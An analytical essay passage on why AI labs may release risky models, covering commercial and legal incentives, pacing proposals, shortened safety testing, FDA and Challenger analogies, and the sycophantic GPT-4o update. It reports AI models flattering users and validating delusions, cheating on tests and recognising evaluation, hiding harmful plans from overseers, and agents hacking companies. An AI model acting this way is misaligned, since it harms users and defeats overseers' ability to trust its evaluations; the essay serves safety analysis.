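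Suppose that releasing a model would be worth $20 billion to its developer and $40 billion to society as a whole. A disaster would cost the developer everything it has, $500 billion, and would cost society $10 trillion. The developer will release the model if the probability of disaster is below 4%, but society gains only if the probability is below 0.4%. At 10%, the developer doesn't release the model. If alignment researchers then reduce the risk to 2%, the developer releases it, and society's expected result is a gain of $40 billion minus a loss of $200 billion. Society is then $160 billion worse off than if the model had not been released, even though the researchers made it five times safer. If they reduce the risk to 0.2%, society has an expected net gain of $20 billion.

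The example assumes the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues note that a developer could also enter the valley by mistake, because nobody can estimate the chance of a large accident precisely. Soares's managers would make this mistake, because they retrain a system until its murderous plans are no longer visible, which doesn't make it any safer. The valley can also appear before release, when a lab decides whether to keep training a model that could do harm during training.

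Guest and colleagues still want more alignment research, but their remedies address the gap between the two thresholds. A licensing body could block a release that meets the developer's threshold but not society's. A windfall clause would commit a developer to giving away profits above some very high level, reducing what it could gain from a risky release. They also recommend better security, because someone who stole the model could release it regardless of the developer's decision.

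### Can safety help a lab win?

Safety can also be a commercial advantage. Customers want systems that follow instructions, and a company that plans to let an AI run its accounts or factories will want good evidence that the AI won't break the law. Governments could refuse to allow a system that a large share of experts consider dangerous. On this view, public alarm will grow as AI approaches AGI, until a lab can't deploy its best system without an alignment solution that nearly everyone accepts. The first lab to find one would win the race, so skimping on alignment would be a commercial mistake.

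Employees can exert similar pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes using recruitment to start what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is describing his own strategy, but a case at a rival gives his account some support. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom argued that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

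But customers pay for the safety they can see. Trout finds that market forces work best against accidents that hurt a product's buyer, and are much less effective when the victims are strangers. A customer will soon notice if an AI deletes her files, but not if it serves her well and would behave differently with more power. If that AI eventually harms somebody else, she may have had no reason to stop paying for it. Commercial pressure therefore gives labs a strong reason to fix the faults that customers meet every day, and a weaker one to look for misalignment that only a specialist could find.

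The record so far also counts against the strongest version of the argument. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Specialists' doubts were not enough to close the market to it. A more frightening accident might change that, but a lab deciding now has to weigh current demand.

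### Shares, credit and promotion

The people who make a lab's decisions may gain or lose from a delay differently than the company does. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in her employer's shares. A delay that cut the share price by 2% would cost her $100,000. If the delay also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would make her shares worthless, that would be worth $50,000 to her, so her shares give her a reason to favour release. The reason is stronger if she plans to sell within a few months, because the price would fall before she sold and the disaster might come after.

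A manager deciding whether to launch a system cares about more than money, and she may put a high value on not helping to cause a catastrophe. But her colleagues can see what a launch achieves, and she can cite its date, team and sales figures when asking for a promotion. If she delays the launch, they can see the lost sales but not any accident the delay prevented. This is an inference from how companies usually reward people, and it would be weaker at a lab that promoted staff for finding problems.

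Trout describes AI founders as prone to overconfidence and lists the winner's curse among the industry's distortions. If several labs make honest but imperfect estimates of the same danger, the lab with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate is likely to be too low. The decision can therefore fall to the lab that most underestimates the danger, even if the labs' estimates are right on average.

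### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in what Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) calls a record offering. OpenAI was also preparing to list. Once a lab is listed, its share price reacts within minutes when it announces a delay, and its employees can sell their shares on the market. A listing also brings in shareholders who may never have heard of the lab's safety commitments.

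In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), technology industry critic Dave Karpf pointed out that Amodei was very worried about the speed of AI development but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Amodei could answer that Anthropic needs capital to stay at the frontier, where it believes it can do the most good. Karpf's example shows that Amodei chose the listing when it competed with slowing development, but it doesn't show how he would treat a particular dangerous model.

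The duties that directors of a listed company owe its shareholders do not force Anthropic to release a model, because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A board could therefore defend delaying a release on good evidence of danger, but the law also leaves it free to give shareholders' interests more weight and release the model. OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, because it requires safety decisions to consider only the company's mission.

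A listing also obliges a company to tell investors about serious risks. According to Clubic's *OpenAI : voici comment l'entreprise veut freiner le développement de l’IA*, Anthropic's listing documents warn that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society. Such a warning protects the company from investors who might later claim that it misled them, but it does not oblige the company to reduce the risk. The duty to disclose could still help safety staff, because executives who play down a serious finding would have to consider whether they are also misleading shareholders.

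### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability raises L, the lab's own loss, which makes waiting more attractive. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. If a near miss can lead to a serious lawsuit, labs have a reason to prevent small accidents, and some of the same precautions may prevent large ones.

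The allegation that the harm was foreseeable may matter most to safety staff. A written warning from an employee could help a plaintiff prove that a company knew of a danger, so an executive who ignores such a warning takes a legal risk as well as a technical one. That legal risk also gives executives a reason to discourage written warnings.

A lawsuit cannot make a company pay more than it has. If OpenAI caused $10 trillion of harm, California could not recover the money. Trout proposes compulsory insurance, which would make a lab pay for risk in advance. He favours requiring cover only for catastrophic risks, from a specialised insurer that the major developers would ideally own jointly. The insurer could inspect labs, set conditions for cover and charge careless developers more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

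If a policy covered $100 billion of damage, cutting the probability of a claim by one percentage point would lower a fair premium by about $1 billion. That saving would pay for half of the direct cost of delay in the example, but would not make up for the lost lead. An insurer could do much more to encourage a lab to wait by refusing to cover it, if the law required labs to be insured.

### Amodei's plan to slow down together

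In the example, $15 billion of the $17 billion cost of waiting is the expected loss from competitors taking the lead. If all the competitors waited too, that loss would fall to zero, and waiting would be worth it for any lab that stood to lose more than $200 billion in a disaster. Both of the main proposals of late 2026 are meant to get all the labs to wait.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers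 used it to advance alignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether the lab was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever other labs did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development.

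He said that pacing would not sacrifice the labs' commercial advantage, but that holds only if they all keep to it. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to unsafe development, she earns about 122 points unless a disaster strikes. When neither can react to the other's choices, switching raises a player's expected score unless unsafe development carries at least a 52% chance of disaster. Real labs can react to one another, which should make cooperation easier, but only if they know what their competitors are doing.

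It is difficult to tell from outside whether a lab is keeping to the speed limit Amodei describes. The New Indian Express compares the limit with arms treaties that capped missiles, and notes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference. Amodei models these evaluators on bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. If evaluators can only report a breach, it is left to the public to punish the lab.

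A pact between competitors to slow development might also be illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat it as a restriction of output. If the court concluded that restricting output was the pact's only purpose, the safety argument for it would probably not make it legal. The law firm advises companies to involve the government, and warns that a pacing agreement may conflict with their duties to shareholders. A cautious general counsel could therefore advise against joining even if the chief executive and the safety staff were in favour.

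Labs also differ in what they would give up by slowing down. An agreement that holds every lab to the same speed keeps them in their current order, which favors the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies most. Amodei could still be right about the danger, but the objection explains why a lab in fourth place, which can only catch up by moving faster than the leaders, might refuse.

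Other chief executives publicly supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the industry to slow down. Elon Musk endorsed it but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab that did this would still have the stronger model for its own research, so its competitors would have little reason to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump and the leaders of six technology companies did sign an accord on safety standards on September 29. He called it "morally binding", but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

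### Pachocki's common limit

An agreement to slow down needs some measure of speed. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one in November. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

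The sum runs over N tokens that the model did not see in training, and p is the probability the model gave each correct token. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that labs agree not to go below a set score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

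OpenAI published its own scores with the essay, although Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of its position. OpenAI therefore accepted a small disadvantage without waiting for other labs to do the same. In the race model, this kind of openness makes a close race more dangerous, but a pact could hardly work without it.

The proposal leaves out the terms a lab would need before it could agree. Pachocki did not name the first limit or say when it would take effect, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. A lab that signed up now would be promising to stop without knowing at what point or for how long.

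Anthropic would have a particular reason to object to an equal limit on perplexity per token, because it would have to stop first. Its models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Scoring every model per character on the same text would remove much of this problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

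A bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A lab could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable, and each lab would have to assume that its competitors were doing so.

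A lab could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might not agree on whether a subtler change to the training data was cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that labs could improve.

Larsen and colleagues worry most that, while the limit holds, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their labs could not yet use at full scale. The longer the pact lasted, the further ahead a lab could get by breaking it, and a developer who had never joined could get the same methods through theft or a leak. They would therefore limit research on training methods too, which would require a lab to let outsiders inspect the work it guards most closely.

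## How do deadlines and group pressure change a safety judgement?

A lab deciding whether to delay a launch needs to know how much danger more safety work would remove. Its safety staff can estimate that only by studying the model, and they have had less and less time to do so. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it sometimes gave them less than a week with a new model, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

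### How long testers have had

In spring 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then squeezed the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal.

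A member of the team that ran the tests defended them, saying that a week was enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

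The fallback plan matters more than the party because it meant OpenAI could act on a bad result and still keep its launch date, so the tests could have changed what the company released. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

OpenAI said it would allow more time in future, and the team member summed up the mood afterwards as "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). One current tester called the change reckless. Comparing it with GPT-4 probably overstates the cut, because OpenAI now releases models much more often and many are revisions of models it has already tested. A revision can still behave very differently from its predecessor,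 as a GPT-4o update did later that month.

Outside testers have less control over their schedule than employees do. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Several teams often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, blamed the testers' dependence on the labs. Companies give them access voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side." Two months later Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic's employees, which should help, though only at Anthropic.

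### What a short window removes

Testers can easily miss rare failures if they have only a few days. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A team that can run 500 tasks a day would need six days. With only three days, it has a 22% chance of missing the behaviour entirely. If the team does see it, it still has to find out what triggers it.

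Some experiments are slow no matter how many computers a team has. To find out how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon, testers may have to fine-tune it (train it further on specialised material) and bring in outside experts. The Decoder, also drawing on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. The safety report for its o3-mini model gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

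New tests take time too. The company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that knowledge of each flaw would cost him $50,000 to $100,000, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Short deadlines affect repairs most, because further training changes a model and testers may have to repeat their work. Some labs save time by testing a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in development. A former OpenAI employee called this bad practice, while the company said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If testers find a serious fault two days before a launch, they don't have time to retrain the model, test it again and ask a colleague to check the result. Unless the lab has something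 like the GPT-4o fallback plan, they have to argue for delaying the launch.

### What drug reviews show about deadlines

AI labs have released too few models, and disclose too little about how they tested them, for a good statistical study of how haste affects safety judgements. Drug regulators, however, have approved thousands of medicines, and researchers can check which ones later caused harm.

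Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Congress then allowed it to charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, and in return set target times for its decisions. The target is six months for urgently needed drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In a paper published in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the company later withdrew it or the FDA required a "black box" warning on its label.

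The FDA objected that the study's data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that he had omitted four or five of the warnings but said that the FDA had also missed many, and he released his raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the original and corrected rates for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. The odds ratios below are calculated from those rounded rates. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that approval near a deadline made no difference.

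| Version | Problems among drugs approved near a deadline | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) | 3.4 |

The link survived the correction, but it rests on very few drugs. The corrected rates amount to about 13 problem drugs near a deadline and 11 among the rest, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.5 to 8. If five of the 13 did not belong on the list, the ratio would fall to about 2 and the interval would include 1, so a dispute over four or five warnings could put the whole finding in doubt.

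Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question with data from a longer period and found that decisions piled up just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested a reason. Staff settle the label's warnings and how doctors should manage the risks in the last stage of a review, and this work may get too little attention when time is short. Staff at an AI lab similarly decide on safeguards and restrictions in the last days before a launch.

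Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also co-written a critique of the 2008 study, and Nardinelli worked at the agency whose decisions were in question, but that doesn't make their criticism wrong. A drug that reaches its deadline may be a harder case, with worrying evidence from the start.

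Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied informal deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They found that regulators around the world approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, although no rule requires it. Approvals also rise in the last ten days of each month. They rise in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. The researchers concluded that reviewers want to finish pending work before a break.

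Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Adverse effects rose further in years when reviewers left more of their approvals until December. December's drugs were no more novel than the others. US drugs whose application dates made them due for a decision in December were also no more harmful than others, so companies had probably not timed their weakest applications to arrive during the rush.

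The evidence is imperfect. The US estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although the European one meets it easily. A widely used drug will also produce more reports than a rarely used one, but the researchers found similar results in the US when they controlled for how widely people used each drug. The 20% figure is a better guide to the likely effect of haste than the odds ratio of 3.4, because it comes from many more drugs and a stronger design. It also comes from a situation closer to that of an AI lab, where the company, not the law, sets the launch date.

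Cohen and colleagues suggest that hurried drug reviewers approve more drugs, rather than reject more, because an approval is visible but the harm prevented by a rejection is not. Companies and patients also protest at a rejection, and the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Managers at AI labs face similar incentives, so time pressure is likely to make a lab err on the side of release.

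### The night before Challenger

Experts can also reach the right conclusion in time and still fail to stop a launch. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that cold could stop the joints' rubber seals, called O-rings, from working.

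According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling heard the forecast at about 2:30 pm Eastern time, 19 hours before the planned launch, and called a meeting of engineers. They were adamant that the temperature would be far below anything they had data for. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering. McDonald wanted this to be an engineering decision, not a management one.

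McDonald also phoned a NASA official at the launch site about the cold and the O-rings, and NASA arranged a conference call for 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a NASA manager on the call, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting more senior officials. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, heard only questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell the officials above him who were responsible for the launch.

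In a second conference call, at 8:45 pm, the engineers presented their charts and advised against launching below 53°F. The forecast for the launch was 26°F. NASA did not accept the advice. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the agency wanted more data to show that temperature alone made the problem more serious than Thiokol had previously said. He conceded that the data were not conclusive, but said they suggested greater risk and that the conditions were far outside the company's experience.

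NASA was in effect asking the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous. Suppose the evidence supported a 10% chance of disaster. The engineers would lose the argument if the rule were to launch unless they could prove that a disaster was likely, but they would win it if the rule were to wait until somebody could show that the chance was below 1%. Proving danger is especially hard in unusual conditions, because nobody has data for them.

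Thiokol then asked to leave the call for a private discussion. Its engineers still opposed the launch, but four senior managers voted without them. According to the Online Ethics Center, Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected most strongly, described the general manager, Jerry Mason, as pressing for launch. Boisjoly also recalled Mason asking Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, whom McDonald had wanted in the room to represent engineering, voted with the other managers. The company returned to the call and recommended launching.

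After the private vote, Thiokol recommended launching, though its engineers still objected. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about these objections or that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Ebeling, who had called the first meeting, did not confront the managers that night, and ten years later he said he should have done more.

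Thiokol was also arguing with its own customer, which put it in a position like that of an outside tester who needs a lab's goodwill to get access to its next model. A lab's employees can also put pressure on the people above them, as when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

### The normalization of deviance

NASA and Thiokol had known for years about problems with the O-rings. Hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights, and since 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

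The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought this was a case of a manager breaking a safety rule to stay on schedule, and she chose it because she wanted to study misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she changed her mind when she read the original documents in the National Archives. The commission had misread how NASA's managers made decisions because it had not understood their technical language. For example, it treated the waivers as reckless, when a waiver was a formal procedure that NASA's rules allowed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as writing that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules".

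She called the process "the normalization of deviance". Engineers noticed damage that the design did not allow for and formally recorded it as a possible danger. They analysed it, then either made a repair or found a reason to think there was enough margin, and accepted the risk. The shuttle flew and came back. At the next review, they compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design.

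Small steps of this kind can add up. If reviewers accept damage up to 20% worse than on the last flight, after ten reviews they could be accepting six times the original damage. Safe returns also reassured shuttle reviewers more than they should have. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, but 24 successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight.

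Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), contrasts this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows that an action is wrong and weighs the likely gain against the penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed signs of such weighing. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a manager who knows he is taking a dangerous risk, but it will do little to deter one who believes that colleagues have examined the risk and found it acceptable.

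Vaughan's account explains the years before the accident better than the evening before it. By then the engineers had noticed that the cold was outside the conditions they had learned to accept, and they said so. Boisjoly's main chart that night was one he had used before, and he told the commission that it also gave the reasons for continuing to fly. He was comfortable with those reasons only for conditions that Thiokol had data for. The managers applied an old justification to a case that the engineers behind it thought it did not cover, and some of the managers reversed their own position to do so. This was closer to giving way under pressure than to failing to see a danger. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the investigators' findings were similar to those from Challenger.

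People inside AI labs have described something similar. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a study that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, whose researchers spoke to more than 200 experts. One of the researchers said that people at frontier labs compared their work to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages the next. Vaughan rejected that comparison for NASA, where engineers analysed the damage after every flight. Her account is more worrying for a lab with a careful safety team, because careful analysis did not prevent the drift at NASA.

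Testing time at OpenAI may have drifted in the same way. In 2024 a member of the testing team thought squeezing the GPT-4o tests into one week was a mistake to avoid in future. By 2025 tests lasting only a few days had apparently become common. No catastrophe had followed the short GPT-4o tests, so managers may have started to judge requests for more time against them. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing how the managers reasoned.

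### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of one occasion when it overruled its testers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from training. OpenAI rates a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more of those that score well. For this update it added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main source of ratings, which had been limiting flattery.

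Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and they seemed to like it. Expert testers then spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

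OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Managers reportedly approved it anyway because users who had it came back more often. If the Times is right, OpenAI ignored a specific and correct warning, which is harder to excuse than ignoring vague unease.

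OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good results but had drawn what they called subjective flags from experts. They launched it because the users in the trial had liked it, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Its account doesn't mention a deadline. The pressure came from the favourable numbers, because the experts had no numbers to support their concerns.

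The good A/B test results did little to rule out flattery. Suppose managers start with a 10% suspicion that an update is sycophantic. A sound update wins its A/B test 70% of the time and a sycophantic one wins 90% of the time, because people enjoy flattery. A win should therefore raise the managers' suspicion slightly, to about 13%. If expert testers object to 60% of sycophantic updates and only 10% of sound ones, their objection should then raise it to 46%. These figures are invented, but they show why managers should ask what a test would have found if the worry were correct. In this case, the A/B results would have looked just as good if the update were sycophantic.

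By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached a very large audience within days. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases concern ChatGPT in general, so they do not measure the harm from this update.

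OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an expert's judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some releases, so that volunteers could report problems earlier. It also promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

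The first of these promises is the most valuable, because it lets a tester stop a launch before she can quantify her concern. But the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A tester who thinks the next model is too agreeable would have to make her case to managers with that target.

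### Can a short review be good enough?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated testing had made its reviews more efficient, which is a reasonable defence. A computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, and if a new model differs little from the last one, a week of testing may be enough. Even the employees who complained about the GPT-4o tests expected the model to pass.

Automation saves less time when nobody knows what to test for. The sycophantic update passed its automated tests partly because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from what it had learned. Those tests will be quick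 to run next time, but OpenAI needed a period of real use to learn what to test for. Chan also worries that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, so good scores from quick tests are weaker evidence than they used to be.

Deadlines can also help by stopping people from putting off hard work, and a review without one might go on long after it had stopped finding anything. The GPT-4o team held its dry runs and arranged a fallback plan because it knew the date. Patients pressed for the FDA's deadlines because slow reviews kept useful drugs from them. Cohen and colleagues accept that faster reviews could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews doesn't account for the patients whom earlier approval helped.

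Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators are too cautious in general, they should relax the standard all year, not only in December. Likewise, if a lab's managers think a week of review is enough for a certain kind of model, they can set that standard in advance and apply it to every model of that kind. A launch date has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, so it doesn't justify a week of review for a model that needs a month. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators take a second look, after the rush, at drugs they approved just before a deadline. A lab could do this too, but a second look after release comes too late for a model that can do irreversible harm.

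The case histories have a different weakness, which is that people study them because they went wrong. Suppose engineers object to half of all launches, and their objections do nothing to predict which launches will fail. About half of all disasters will still follow an objection, and the engineers who objected will seem to have foreseen them. To learn how much weight an objection deserves, we also need to know how often engineers objected before launches that went well. Challenger and the sycophantic update can show how a group comes to overrule its experts, but not how often it is wrong to do so. The drug studies avoid this problem because they count safe drugs as well as harmful ones, and they find a smaller and more disputed effect than the case histories might suggest.

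The selection also works in the other direction, because when managers overrule a correct warning and are lucky, there is no investigation and outsiders never hear of it. Bad decisions may therefore be more common than the known disasters suggest. Some labs do wait, though. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security. By then its systems had hacked other companies, and 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law. Its managers were under heavy outside pressure to delay, while the engineers at Thiokol had no such pressure supporting them.

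## Where does the influence of safety staff come from, and what uses it up?

OpenAI's managers delayed Astra when state officials were already pressing them over safety. Usually nobody outside a lab is watching, and a safety researcher who wants a delay has to persuade her colleagues herself. A few people have formal authority, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The rest rely on social capital, meaning their colleagues' trust in them.

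Social capital is easier to lose than formal power. An officer who uses a written veto badly still has it afterward, but one embarrassing mistake can change the opinions that social capital depends on. However, social capital can also work where no rule applies. Colleagues may bring a problem to an engineer they trust months before any formal review, and a manager may give her the benefit of the doubt two days before a launch. Even formal powers like a veto need some goodwill behind them, as OpenAI's board found after it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

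### Idiosyncrasy credit

Leaders seem both to uphold their group's norms and to have more freedom than anyone to change them. The psychologist Edwin Hollander argued in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958) that they do these things at different times. A newcomer builds up favourable impressions by behaving as the group expects and being good at its work. Later she can draw on those impressions to behave in ways the group would not accept from someone else.

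He called this store of good impressions idiosyncrasy credit, and measured it by how far a member can depart from the group's expectations before the others punish her. Competence at the group's main task adds to it, and so do unrelated qualities such as friendliness or a reputation elsewhere. Each recent departure from those expectations reduces it. When a member runs out of credit, the others press her to leave or stop thinking of her as one of them.

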